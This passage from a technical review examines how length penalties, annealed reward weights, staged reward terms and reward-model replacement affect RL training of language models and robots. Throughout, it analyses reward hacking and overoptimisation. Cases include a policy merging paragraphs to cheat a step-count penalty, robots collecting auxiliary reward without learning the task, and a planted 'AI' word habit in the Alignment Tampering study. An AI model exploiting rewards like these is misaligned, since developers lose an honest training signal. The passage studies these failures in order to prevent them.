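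They also tested a harsher version that cut responses off at the target length instead of penalising the excess. Training became unstable, with enormous updates and a collapse in entropy. Many responses contained meaningless repetition, and the average response was even longer than before. ThinkPrune also cuts responses off, apparently without these problems, perhaps because its limit is the same for every problem, stays fixed throughout a round and appears in the prompt.

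### Small penalties can have large effects

Under standard GRPO, starting a length penalty at a very small weight and raising it gradually may not soften the penalty as intended. Robotics researchers introduce other penalties this way.

Under GRPO, a length penalty that developers mean to phase in can affect some groups of responses at full strength from the first update. Suppose the reward subtracts β for every token, and a group consists of two wrong responses, one 1,000 tokens long and the other 1,200. GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group mean by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Both quantities are proportional to β, so β cancels out, and the shorter response gets an advantage of +1 and the longer one −1, however small β is. The same cancellation occurs in larger groups when the responses are all wrong or all correct and only length separates their rewards.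 Dr. GRPO avoids it by skipping the division.

In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model a bonus for short correct answers and added a length-based term for wrong ones. Training collapsed even when the second term had a weight of 0.01, one-thirtieth of the bonus's weight. By step 800, accuracy on MATH500 had fallen from 88.8% to 65.4%, and average length from 5,553 tokens to 1,005. Training also collapsed at weights of 0.05 and 0.10.

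Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to the pressure to shorten wrong answers. But their formula for these runs penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones, which should encourage longer wrong answers, so the cause of the collapse is less certain than the collapse itself.

Removing the term for wrong answers didn't reliably prevent collapse either. Two runs that differed only in their random starting conditions finished with 84.4% and 59.6% accuracy. That 25-point difference is almost as large as the gap on MATH500 between one drop and three in Hammoud and colleagues' experiment. The results of length training can evidently vary a lot between runs, so comparing single runs gives only weak evidence about schedules.

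A fixed penalty can also give shorter, less accurate answers a higher reward. In *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), a small Llama model received 1 for a correct answer and lost 0.005 per token. After 50 steps, its responses to GSM8K problems had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. By those test figures, its average reward rose from about 0.15 to 0.21. This is overoptimisation, with accuracy as the gold reward. Phasing in the same penalty would not change which answers scored better once it reached full strength.

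The penalty for wrong answers can greatly affect both response length and accuracy. When wrong answers carried no penalty in *ExpThink* (2026), responses shrank from about 7,600 tokens to under 500 within 100 steps, and accuracy on a competition benchmark fell from about 55% to below 35%. With a penalty setting of 0.5, length fell smoothly from about 7,300 tokens to 2,600 over 364 steps, and accuracy rose above 65%.

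### Floors and stopping rules

A length floor can keep answers from getting ever shorter if the reward stops favouring shorter answers below it. ThinkPrune has such a floor at every stage, because a correct answer of 500 tokens gets no more reward than one of 1,900. Hammoud and colleagues' main reward gives less for answers shorter than the target. When they instead gave the full length reward to everything below the target, average length fell from 135 tokens to 94 and average accuracy from 57.9% to 55.0%.

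Lee and colleagues propose a method that sets the target length at 85% of the recent average for correct answers, but never below a fixed minimum. The weight on brevity rises by 2% at a time while accuracy holds up, and falls by 5% at a time if accuracy drops by two points or more. This cut average length on MATH500 by 62%, with accuracy almost unchanged at 88.4%. However, a correct answer below the minimum still earns more reward the shorter it gets. Reducing the weight also has no effect in groups where every answer is correct, because GRPO cancels the weight out. The method therefore depends on groups with both correct and wrong answers to slow the shortening.

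Developers can also stop penalising length before the collapse. Li and colleagues do this when accuracy begins a sustained decline, then reward only correctness for a while. After one such switch, a 7-billion-parameter model took 15 steps to begin recovering accuracy and 25 to start giving longer answers. Li and colleagues attribute the delay to the optimiser, presumably because of its momentum. If developers have tightened a criterion too far, relaxing it may therefore not help immediately.

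Wu and colleagues needed a stopping rule for a different reason. Their method, Step Pruner, penalises the number of reasoning steps, which it estimates by counting paragraphs. At first, the policy shortened its answers by removing redundant steps. Later, it began merging several steps into one long paragraph, which lowered the count without removing any reasoning. Wu and colleagues stop training when total length stops falling, because after that the policy is mostly merging steps.

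They also tried different weights for this penalty. With weights between 0.0001 and 0.01, training was fairly stable and answers ended up at similar lengths. With a weight of 0.1, the policy began merging paragraphs early and its final answers were longer, although accuracy on MATH500 stayed high. This is some of the most direct evidence that a stronger penalty can lead to an exploit sooner. But each weight applied from the first update, so the experiment shows the effect of the penalty's size, not of how abruptly it is introduced. Raising the weight gradually might have given the policy more time to remove redundant steps first, but merging paragraphs would still have earned more reward at every weight.

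## Adding penalties and new reward terms at once or gradually

Robotics researchers have compared introducing penalties all at once with introducing them gradually. Robots did much better if they learned the task before any penalties applied, but how quickly the penalties then came in made little difference. This probably holds only when the penalties are compatible with the task. The few comparisons in language models are small, and the researchers changed other things at the same time.

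### Learning the task before the penalties

A robot's reward often has one part for doing the task and another for how the robot moves. In *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani combine the two as

r = (1 − w) · r_base + w · r_aux.

The base reward, r_base, measures success at the task. The auxiliary reward, r_aux, penalizes things like jerky or forceful movement, and the weight w sets the balance between the two. *Reward annealing* means changing a weight such as w gradually during training. Here the robot first trains with w = 0, so only task success counts, and w later rises to a target value.

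An invented example shows why the order matters. Suppose a robot's score per step is (1 − w) × task reward − w × effort penalty. A beginner's clumsy movements earn a task reward of 0.05 and a penalty of 1, while a skilled robot earns 0.8 with a penalty of 0.4. A robot that stands still gets zero for both. With w = 0.5, the skilled robot scores 0.2 and the beginner scores −0.475, so the easiest way for the beginner to improve its score is to stop moving, and it may never become skilled. With w = 0, the beginner scores 0.05, so moving is better than standing still.

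For this beginner, moving stops being worthwhile once w exceeds about 0.05, so raising w slowly from the first step would help only if the robot learned quickly. Above w = 2/3, standing still earns more reward than moving even for the skilled robot, whatever schedule is used.

In *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal in simulation. Light penalties on joint torque and speed led to unnatural movement, and heavy ones led the robot to stand still. They therefore multiplied every cost that wasn't part of the main objective by a factor k, which started at 0.3 and became k^0.997 after each update. Under this rule, k reaches 0.41 after 100 updates, 0.61 after 300 and 0.90 after 800, and no single update raises it by more than about 0.001.

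With the trained controller, the real robot ran at 1.5 metres per second, 25% faster than its previous record. Hwangbo and colleagues chose the starting value of k to keep the robot from standing still, and they suspected that many other rules for raising k would have worked about as well.

### When to switch and how fast

*Decoupling Task and Behavior* tests this kind of schedule on 12 DeepMind Control Suite tasks with simulated bodies such as walkers and fish, four ManiSkill3 robot-arm tasks, and a task in which a mobile robot has to reach a goal around obstacles. The researchers used two actor-critic algorithms, SAC and TD3, with three random seeds. They compared learning the task first with training on the full reward from the start.

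| Tasks | Measure | Full reward from the start | Task first |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control Suite | Average task reward | 0.419 | 0.594 |
| DeepMind Control Suite | Average full reward | 0.637 | 0.690 |
| ManiSkill3, target weight 0.25 | Success rate | 62.1% | 97.6% |
| Mobile robot, three target weights | Success rate | 52.4% | 65.8% |

Learning the task first did not help on ManiSkill3 when the target weight was 0.75. Success fell to nearly zero under both approaches, perhaps because the penalties outweighed the task reward.

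On some tasks, training on the full reward from the start produced a higher total reward but less success. This happened mostly where the robot collected auxiliary reward without learning the task, which is a form of reward hacking.

The researchers tried three automatic rules for deciding when to end the task-only stage:

- *Actor fit* waits until the critic has predicted a future reward above 50 for the robot's chosen actions throughout a window of 20,000 steps.
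- *Base reward* waits until the average task reward reaches 0.5, where 1 is the maximum.
- *Convergence* waits until the task reward stops rising. It fits a line through recent averages and switches when the slope stays close to zero. The reward must also be at least 1.5 times what random actions earned, so that a flat start doesn't count as a plateau.

The first two rules set about the same standard on the DeepMind tasks, because a steady task reward of 0.5 per step adds up to a future reward of 50 when each later step counts 1% less than the one before. Neither rule triggered on the fish-swimming task, because the robot never reached that standard. The convergence rule doesn't need a separate threshold for each task, so the researchers used it for their main results.

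They also tried switching after a fixed 250,000, 500,000 or one million steps. Switching at 250,000 steps did worse than the other fixed times and the rules, which all gave similar results. It still beat training on the full reward from the start. The first stage has to be long enough for the robot to learn the task, but after that the exact timing seems to matter little.

They then compared an instant switch to w = 0.5 with linear and cosine-shaped increases over 50,000, 100,000 or 200,000 steps. In the slowest linear version, w rose by only 0.0025 every 1,000 steps. All versions performed similarly on the five tasks used for this comparison, with a slight tendency for longer transitions to do better.

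This is close to a direct test of abruptness, and it gives little support to the idea that sudden changes cause lasting harm. It is less informative about temporary bursts of odd behaviour just after an instant switch, because the researchers averaged the results over the last 50,000 steps of two-million-step runs. Such behaviour could have disappeared long before then.

An earlier version of this work, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (Freitag, Ceder and colleagues, 2025), used only instant switches. It kept the task reward at full weight and added w · r_aux to it. With four random seeds, this did as well as or better than training on the full reward from the start on almost every task. On tasks such as spinning an object with a finger, robots trained on the full reward from the start got most of their reward from the auxiliary terms and never learned the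 task. Switching suddenly to the full reward after the robot had learned the task avoided this reward hacking.

### Re-scoring old experience

Stored experience may help explain why sudden switches did so little harm. SAC and TD3 learn from a replay buffer, which holds up to a million past steps. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* stores the task reward and the auxiliary reward separately and combines them using the current w each time the algorithm reuses a step. A step with a task reward of 0.6 and an effort penalty of 0.4 counts as 0.6 when w = 0 and as 0.1 when w = 0.5. A sudden change in w can make the critic's predictions out of date, but the critic can immediately relearn from many past steps rescored with the new w.

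On two tasks, the researchers erased either the buffer or the trained networks at the switch. Erasing the networks briefly destabilised training, and erasing the buffer made the reward more variable. Final performance was similar in both cases. However, they used only two random seeds, and because w changed gradually, an erased buffer soon refilled with steps from a robot still training mostly on the task.

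*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) describes a similar practice for rewards learned from feedback. Its method re-scores the whole buffer after every reward update, as several earlier methods do. It also collects feedback less often as training goes on, giving the agent more time to adapt to each new reward. GRPO usually trains on fresh rollouts, so developers who change the reward have little old experience to re-score.

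Changing a weight in the middle of an episode can also create a new exploit. Robots often get a progress bonus equal to the change in a potential Φ, which measures how close they are to the goal. Moving away and coming back should earn nothing overall. But if the weight on the bonus rises from 0.5 to 1 before the robot comes back, a robot that moves away by one unit loses 0.5 and then gains 1 on its return, for a net gain of 0.5.

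*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the correct form of the bonus as

γ · w(k+1) · Φ(s′) − w(k) · Φ(s),

where the robot moves from state s to state s′ at step k and γ is the discount. Each potential then has the weight that applied at its own time, and the detour no longer pays. The problem is tiny when annealing is slow. In a 300-step episode during a 200,000-step linear transition, w completes only 0.15% of its rise. It doesn't arise at all when a language model gets a single reward at the end of each response.

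### When the new term works against the old one

Keeping the old reward as part of the new one isn't enough to make a sudden switch safe. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* had reasonably expected such switches to be fairly safe, because updates before and after the switch should point partly in the same direction.

Their own mobile robot experiment shows why. In one version of its reward, the 10 points for reaching the goal were part of the base reward, so raising w to 0.5 cut them to 5. At that weight the auxiliary terms could add up to 0.75 points per step, so seven steps at the maximum gave more reward than reaching the goal. The SAC-based robot had trouble learning the task, and the researchers fixed this by keeping the goal reward at 10 for every value of w.

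A more serious conflict appeared when Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani (2024), in *Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated truck with PPO. They started with penalties for crashes and a cost for the driver's time, then added the cost of energy and finally a payment for reaching the destination, introducing each new term at full strength. The table shows how often the truck reached its destination after each stage, both with the original costs and with a version that divided the driver and energy costs by the distance covered in each step.

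| Training | Original costs | Costs divided by distance |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and driver's time | 44.80% | 57.45% |
| Energy cost added | 10.35% | 49.15% |
| Payment for arriving added | 7.15% | 73.50% |
| All terms from the start | 2.50% | 73.25% |

With the original costs, adding the energy term cut the truck's average speed from 11.4 to 3.8 metres per second, and most runs ran out of time. By the paper's formulas, driving at a steady 22 metres per second costs about 2.3 cents a second, compared with about 1.5 cents at 3 metres per second. Per metre, however, the faster truck costs about 0.1 cents and the slower one about 0.5. An agent that gives most weight to near-term costs may therefore drive slowly, even though driving faster would make the whole trip cheaper. Dividing by distance removed much of this incentive.

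Here too, the new reward included the old one at full weight, yet performance collapsed. The scale of the costs was probably more to blame than the sudden introduction of the energy cost, because training on all the terms from the start did even worse, and rescaling the costs greatly improved both approaches. Increasing the energy cost slowly would probably have led to the same crawling once it reached full size. With the rescaled costs, adding the energy cost caused a smaller drop that later reversed, and staged training ended up no better than training on all the terms from the start.

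Developers can check for this kind of conflict before they add a term. Suppose each update changes a response's probability in proportion to its advantage. The update then increases the average base reward if the base reward and the new total tend to rise together across responses, which means that their covariance is positive. Since the new total is (1 − w) · r_base + w · r_aux, the covariance is

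(1 − w) · Var(r_base) + w · Cov(r_base, r_aux).

Suppose r_base is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and r_aux scores brevity. Correct answers average 0.2 for brevity and wrong ones 0.8, because the wrong ones skip steps. The covariance is then proportional to 1 − 1.6w, which is positive when w is below 0.625. A jump to w = 0.5 still pushes accuracy up, though less strongly than before. At w = 0.75 the reward pushes accuracy down, and phasing in the weight only delays this. Developers would need to repeat the check during training because the policy's responses change.

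Developers sometimes want a new penalty to conflict with what the policy has learned. Baldo and colleagues, for example, penalised replies for bad habits that the reward model had encouraged, in order to reverse them. Phasing in such a penalty would let the policy gain from the exploit for longer. If an exploit adds 0.3 points to the reward and the penalty for it rises steadily from zero to 0.5 over 200 updates, the exploit still raises the total reward for the first 120. Applying the full penalty at once would make the exploit lower the reward immediately, provided that the exploit is reliably detected.

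### Sudden and gradual changes in language models

The closest comparison in language models is *ToolRL* (2025), which trained small models to call software tools. One part of its reward was for using the right format, and the other was for choosing the right tool and filling in its parameters correctly. The researchers wanted the models to learn formatting first because it was easier, so they tried schedules that gave more weight to tool choice and parameters over time.

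In the sudden version, they tripled the range of the correctness reward and halved the range of the format reward at step 30, roughly a quarter of the way through training. In the gradual version, the two ranges started equal and moved apart steadily until the end of training. The table shows overall accuracy on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a test of tool use, and the ratio of the correctness range to the format range.

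| | Fixed, original | Fixed, smaller correctness range | Sudden change | Gradual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness range ÷ format range | 6 | 2 | 2, then 12 | 1, rising to 3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 46.2% | 39.5% | 38.9% | 45.7% |
| Qwen 3B | 53.0% | 51.8% | 50.7% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3B | 44.1% | 42.5% | 41.3% | 46.9% |

All three models scored between three and seven points higher after the gradual change than after the sudden one. For the smallest model, much of the difference came from recognising when no available tool was relevant, which it did 57% of the time after the gradual change and 11% after the sudden one. *ToolRL* concludes that sudden shifts in reward scale may harm training.

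However, the two schedules started and finished with different balances between the rewards, so they differed in more than speed. The sudden version also had the same reward for its first 30 steps as the fixed version with the smaller correctness range. It finished within about a point of that version for every model, so the switch itself may have had very little effect.

This may be because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. If every rollout in a group has the same format score, tripling the correctness reward leaves the advantages unchanged. The format reward had risen sharply by step 30, so the format scores were probably identical within many groups. Differences between runs could account for some of the remaining gap.

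Another experiment in *ToolRL* added a bonus for longer reasoning and either fixed its target length or steadily doubled it over training. The rising target gave lower accuracy than the fixed one for all three models. Longer reasoning didn't help much with these tasks in the first place.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the same cancellation in a model trained to decline questions it was unsure about. The prompt gave a confidence target p, and the model earned 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −p/(1 − p) for a wrong answer. The penalty for a wrong answer was therefore 9 points at p = 0.9 and 1 point at p = 0.5. But most groups contained only one or two different reward values, so dividing by the standard deviation usually removed the effect of the penalty's size, and the model declined equally often whatever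 the target. Without that division, it declined about 19% of questions at p = 0.1 and 49% at p = 0.9.

A penalty of 9 points also made training less stable, so He and colleagues multiplied all the rewards for each target p by (1 − p)^b and raised b steadily from 0 to 1 during training. At p = 0.9, the penalty for a wrong answer shrank from 9 to 0.9 and the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 0.1. Their ratio stayed the same, so the best choice between answering and declining did not change.

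With b fixed at 0, the model learned to distinguish targets early, but the share of questions it declined fluctuated sharply. With b fixed at 1, it barely learned to distinguish them. Test results were broadly similar across the settings, though the schedule gave the highest overall accuracy when the model had to answer every question. This supports starting with a strong signal and weakening it later, the opposite of the usual advice for penalties. *Self-Credit* (2026) similarly starts with a heavy penalty for repeated failed searches, then reduces it to allow more exploration.

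### Small experiments with mixed results

*The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid* (Sahoo, 2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school maths. The strict reward gave credit for exactly correct answers, plus a small bonus for format. The more forgiving reward gave partial credit for near misses and also scored fluency, visible reasoning steps and consistency. Sahoo also tested a steady shift from the forgiving reward to the strict one between steps 50 and 150 of a 200-step run, as well as a shift in the opposite direction.

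The strict reward alone reached 40% accuracy, the forgiving one 28%, and both mixed schedules 33%. With one random seed and 100 test problems, the seven-point gap between the strict reward and the mixed schedules could easily be chance. According to the paper's abstract, the mixed schedules were more stable, but in its results the schedule that moved from forgiving to strict had the most variable reward of the four. That measure doesn't separate changes in the model's answers from changes in how they were scored.

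The result still suggests a risk in starting with a lenient reward, which is useful only if what the model learns from it carries over to the strict one. The lenient reward gave credit for qualities that the strict one didn't require, and the model trained on it alone quickly improved its fluency score without improving much at maths.

Student experiments on arithmetic puzzles show that a staged curriculum can fail for reasons other than abruptness. The students changed the puzzles but kept the reward the same. They started a small Qwen model on easier puzzles and added harder ones at steps 33 and 66. When they defined difficulty by the number of terms in a puzzle, reward fell to zero by about step 60, and the final model solved none of 50 test puzzles in 16 attempts each. When they defined it by the starting model's results, the final model solved 16 of the 50. The stage changes were equally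 sudden in both runs, so suddenness alone can't explain the collapse.

A later run used larger early pools, transitions at steps 30 and 70, and half the learning rate. It stayed stable and solved 39 puzzles at its best checkpoint. Training without a curriculum solved 38. Because the stable run changed several settings at once, it doesn't show that the later final transition kept training stable.

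### Newer schedules

Several recent methods tighten a graded reward by making it more sensitive to small errors. *Smooth Operator* (2026) trains a vision-language model to estimate quantities such as positions in space. Its reward has a sharpness k that determines how quickly the score drops as the error grows, and k follows an S-shaped curve,

k(t) = k_min + (k_max − k_min) · σ(10 · (t/T − 0.5)),

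where t is the current step, T is the total number of steps and σ is the logistic function. About 85% of the increase happens in the middle half of training. *Q-DeepSight* (2026) uses a similar curve for a model that rates image quality. In both cases, the aim is to give useful feedback on poor early answers and still distinguish good answers from very good ones later.

Other methods change the weights in stages. *ToolSample* (2025) also trains models to call tools. It emphasises format first, then the names of tools and parameters, and finally the parameter values, which are the hardest to get right. All the parts stay in the reward, so the model still earns reward for what it learned earlier, but their relative weights change sharply between stages.

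Basing the timing on the model's progress may work better than fixing it in advance. In *DHRCL* (2026), which trains models to write code, moving between reward stages according to the trend in training did better than either switching at predetermined times or keeping one combined reward throughout. Timing mattered less in the robotics results, as long as the switch didn't come too early.

Waiting for a plateau has a drawback under GRPO, though. If nearly every answer is correct by then, the new term determines the advantages almost alone and can drive large policy updates until wrong answers reappear. This was less likely with the robots because their rewards scored every step on a graded scale and the critic's predictions still reflected the task. Developers who use GRPO may do better to add the new term while some groups still contain both correct and wrong answers.

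*Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses extra reward terms temporarily, and only one at a time so that they can't interfere with each other. At regular intervals, the method tests the policy on a separate set of legal problems and uses the score alone to decide when to activate or retire a term. This is meant to get training past plateaus and to limit reward hacking, since a term that raises the training reward without improving the test score can be dropped. The score becomes less independent as a check the more often it is used for these decisions, so developers would still need another set of problems for the final evaluation.

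## Replacing the reward model during training

Replacing a reward model can change the score of every response, whereas adding a penalty changes only one part of the reward. In the most thorough study of repeated replacement, resetting the policy to its starting point at each swap worked best. Policies that had already exploited the old reward model and continued training without a reset failed to recover. The state of the policy at the time of the swap therefore seems to matter a great deal. The study did not test whether gradual replacement works better than sudden replacement.

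### Why reward models go out of date

A reward model learns from the responses of an early version of the policy, and its scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from that version. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the resulting overoptimisation cheaply by using a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained a smaller reward model on the large model's judgements, then treated the large model's scores as the true, or "gold", reward. Most later experiments on replacing reward models use the same setup.

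*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that the problem can remain even with unlimited comparisons from the early policy. A reward model usually can't represent human preferences exactly, so training fits it to the responses it sees at the expense of others. A model fitted to the early policy's responses is therefore generally less accurate on the current policy's responses than it could be.

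Developers therefore repeat the whole process, which researchers call iterated RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Each round has three steps:

1. The current policy writes pairs of responses, and judges pick the better one in each pair.
2. Developers train a new reward model on these choices, often together with earlier ones.
3. They train a policy against the new reward model.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes replacing the reward model during training as normal practice in production systems, where training is rarely a single pass. Developers can also keep the old reward model and subtract penalties for specific unwanted behaviors, but this only addresses behaviors they have noticed.

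### Four rounds of replacement

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this loop. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the gold reward model had 7 billion. In each round, they used the gold model to compare pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model on those comparisons, and then trained the policy against the new reward model for 6,000 PPO steps. They measured the results on 2,000 unseen instructions. They used eight random seeds for every set-up except one, which had four.

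They compared several options for three choices that developers face in each round.

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used to train the new reward model | Latest round only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; all rounds pooled | Pooling gave the highest gold reward |
| Reward models used to score the policy | Latest only; average score of all; lowest score of all; one model with averaged parameters | Combining models helped little at 70 million parameters and more at 160 million |
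| Starting point for the policy | Supervised model; a point between the last round's start and finish; last round's final policy | The supervised model was the most robust |

The supervised model is the policy before RL, trained only to imitate example responses. With pooled data and the policy restarting from this model each round, the gap between the training reward and the gold reward narrowed over successive rounds. Gains levelled off after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after four.

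The KL penalty was very weak (β = 0.0001), so policies could move far from the supervised model. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that had restarted from the supervised model still had a positive gold reward at that divergence, regardless of which comparisons the reward model was trained on.

Pooling comparisons from all the rounds probably helped mainly by providing more data. By the fourth round, the pooled set contained four times as many comparisons as either of the other two sets. Sampling from all the rounds while keeping the total fixed did only slightly better than using the latest round alone, so the variety of the older comparisons seems to have added little.

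Averaging the scores of all the reward models comes closest to blending old and new. The new model supplies half the score in the second round and a quarter in the fourth. This did no better than switching entirely to the latest model when the reward models were smaller, but it came close to the results of pooling the data when they were larger. The weights stayed fixed within each round, so training did not shift gradually from the old models to the new one. In the fourth round, an error in the first reward model still affected a quarter of the score.

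Of these options, only using the lowest score is certain to make the reward stricter. Adding another reward model to the set can lower a response's score but never raise it, and an exploit scores well only if every model gives it a high score. The models' scores need to be on the same scale for this to work. Adding ten points to every score from one model wouldn't change how it ranks responses, but that model would rarely give the lowest score.

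### Restarting or continuing the policy

The choice of starting policy had some of the clearest effects. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. A version that restarted from the supervised model but sampled comparisons the same way improved in every round.

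They attribute the failure to falling entropy, which would have left few good alternatives for a better reward model to reinforce. The continued policy also generated the responses compared in the next round, and comparisons between very similar responses provide little information about what people prefer. The poor results may therefore reflect weaker reward models as well as a worse starting point.

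The intermediate option averages the model's parameters from the start and end of the previous round, so it keeps only part of what the model learned. Gold reward improved over the rounds on average, but the runs that had overoptimised the most didn't recover. This option worked better with the larger reward models, perhaps because they led to less overoptimisation in the first place.

The most robust set-up restarts the policy from the supervised model with each new reward model. The restarted policy has not trained on the old reward, so it avoids the transition that a phased change is meant to soften. However, each round discards the previous round's policy training and has only a limited time to improve on the supervised model.

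These results suggest that developers who want to keep training a policy should replace its reward model before the policy badly overoptimises against it. They don't show that blending the old and new reward models over many updates would have saved the failed runs. If the policy's outputs had already lost most of their variety, a slower switch might only have prolonged training on a misleading reward.

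### When continuing works

Continuing can work well in other conditions. Ackermann and colleagues kept training the same policy while replacing its reward model once or twice. Instead of collecting new comparisons, they retrained the reward model on the old ones, giving more weight to responses that the current policy was likely to write. In principle, the weight for a pair of responses a and b is

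w = π_now(a) · π_now(b) / (π_first(a) · π_first(b)),

where π_first is the policy that wrote them and π_now is the current policy. If the current policy is twice as likely to write a and three times as likely to write b, the pair counts six times as much.

At each swap, they also made the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty. They reset the critic and the optimiser's running averages, since both came from training on the old reward. On a Reddit summarisation task, a gold reward model scored the trained policy's summary higher than a reference summary 62.9% of the time with standard PPO. This win rate was 71.4% with one swap and 73.6% with two, averaged over three seeds.

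Much of the improvement may have come from moving the KL reference. In a separate single-seed comparison, standard PPO had a win rate of 59.6%. With the reward unchanged, resetting the critic and optimiser raised it only to 60.0%, while moving the KL reference raised it to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one swap and 71.7% with two.

The new reward models probably didn't differ much from the old ones, because the researchers raised the weights to the power 0.001 to reduce noise. With that exponent alone, a pair that had become a thousand times more likely would count only 0.7% more. The weighting could still have had some effect, since likelihood ratios for whole responses can be far larger than a thousand.

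They also varied how long the policy trained before each swap. Swapping every 100,000 training samples gave better results than swapping every 50,000 or 25,000. They suspect this is because a newly reset critic gives poor estimates at first, so with frequent swaps the policy spends more of its training with a poor critic. If each swap resets the critic, this is a reason not to split one replacement into many small ones under PPO. It doesn't apply to GRPO, which has no critic.

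Continuing training may have succeeded here and failed for Wolf and colleagues partly because the KL penalty was stronger here (β = 0.05 rather than 0.0001), although the two experiments' rewards were not necessarily on the same scale. A policy that stays closer to its starting point is more likely to still produce varied, reasonable responses when the reward model is replaced.

### Resetting the reference model

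In a 2026 paper, Ackermann and colleagues kept the same reward model throughout training but changed the reference policy. About every 200 updates, they did a *reference reset*, making the current policy the new reference. Each reset drops the KL penalty to zero, and the penalty grows again as the policy moves away from the new reference.

In theory, this should have the same effect as using a weaker penalty. If the policy reaches its optimum under the penalty before every reset, each of k rounds multiplies a response's probability by exp(r/β), apart from a constant:

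π_k(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(k · r(y)/β).

This is also the best policy for a single run with a penalty of β/k. Five rounds with β = 0.3 should therefore lead to the same policy as one run with β = 0.06.

When Ackermann and colleagues compared these two settings, the training rewards were fairly similar after 1,200 updates, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets. No fixed penalty strength matched the resets. They also tried keeping the original reference and lowering β in stages, so that each stage had the same theoretical optimum as with resets. This did better than a fixed penalty but not as well as resets. Two training schedules with the same theoretical optimum can therefore produce policies of different quality.

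Ackermann and colleagues explain this by arguing that the reward model tends to be more accurate at flatter peaks, where a policy keeps its reward when its parameters change slightly. An exploit may instead depend on a narrow quirk of the reward model, so that a small change to the policy loses much of the reward. After each reset, updates first became much larger, then shrank once the reward had levelled off. The policy's sensitivity to small changes and the reward model's error shrank with them.

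This process takes time, so resetting as soon as the reward stops rising can lose much of the benefit. Longer gaps between resets generally gave better results but used more compute. The large updates immediately after a reset did not prevent a good final result, which is mild evidence that brief disturbances aren't always a sign of lasting harm. But a reset relaxes a constraint, so these results don't show how a policy would respond to a stricter reward.

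The benefit also depended on the task. On Reddit summaries, resets raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for a 1-billion-parameter model and from 54.1% to 70.2% for a half-billion-parameter model, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model gained nothing. On a chatbot task with three model sizes, resets had a higher win rate than an ordinary KL penalty for one size (17.4% vs. 16.9%) and a lower one for the other two (27.1% vs. 27.6%, and 49.2% vs. 52.8%).

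### Why an old reward can keep its influence

The same formula shows what happens when developers replace the reward model and reset the reference at the same time. If every round reaches its optimum, the final policy is

π_k(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp((r₁(y) + r₂(y) + … + r_k(y))/β).

The policy behaves as though it had trained once on the average of all the reward models, with a penalty of β/k, so each old model counts as much as the newest.

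Suppose the first reward model mistakenly scores an exploit one point above an honest response, and the second correctly scores it one point below. With β = 0.5, the first round makes the exploit about 7.4 (e²) times more common relative to the honest response. The second round divides that ratio by 7.4, returning it to its starting value. If the policy had restarted from the original model instead, the second reward model would have made the exploit 7.4 times rarer relative to the honest response than at the start. Keeping the original model as the KL reference would give the same result if the policy could still reach the optimum.

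Wolf and colleagues also moved the KL reference when they continued training a policy, so the formula gives another possible reason old errors persisted. This can't be the whole explanation, because their penalty was so weak that the policies were probably far from the theoretical optimum.

Developers who reset the reference policy should first check that the new one is free of serious exploits. Otherwise, the KL penalty will help preserve exploits that the new reward model is meant to remove.

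### New comparisons can miss an old exploit

Iterated RLHF relies on new comparisons to correct the old reward model's errors, which becomes difficult when nearly every response contains the same exploit. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) created an extreme case by training a policy to link a harmless habit with quality. When a prompt contained "can you", the policy's better responses tended to mention "AI" and its worse ones did not.

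The judge, GPT-4.1, preferred the better responses. In the first set of comparisons, the word appeared only in the preferred response in 41% of pairs and only in the rejected response in 0.1%, and the reward model learned to favour the word as well as quality. PPO then raised the share of responses containing the word from 19% to almost 100%.

Hahm and colleagues ran five rounds, pooling all the comparisons and restarting the policy each time, the combination that Wolf and colleagues found most robust. The habit spread just as strongly in the second and third rounds. It spread more slowly in the fourth and was largely suppressed in the fifth, but by then response quality was also improving more slowly.

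The new data were slow to help because the policy that supplied them used the word "AI" in nearly every response. If both responses in a pair contain the word, the judge's choice gives the reward model no information about whether the word itself is good, so the pair can only dilute the older data. The first round used 5,120 prompts and each later round added 2,560. If none of the new pairs had the word only in the preferred response, the share of pairs that did would fall from 41% to 27%, 21%, 16% and then 14% over the next four rounds.

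The judge, GPT-4.1, could have supplied the missing information. When Hahm and colleagues showed it pairs of responses that differed mainly in whether they contained "AI", it preferred the one without the word 79% of the time. Developers who already know about an exploit can therefore add matched pairs like these instead of relying only on the policy's own responses.

Collecting comparisons earlier would also help. If a share q of responses contains an exploit, the probability that exactly one of two independent responses to the same prompt contains it is 2q(1 − q). When 60% of replies open with "Okay", as in the counselling experiment by Baldo and colleagues, 48% of pairs differ in whether they do so, compared with about 4% when the share is 98%. Developers who wait until an exploit is almost universal therefore get about one-twelfth as many useful pairs.

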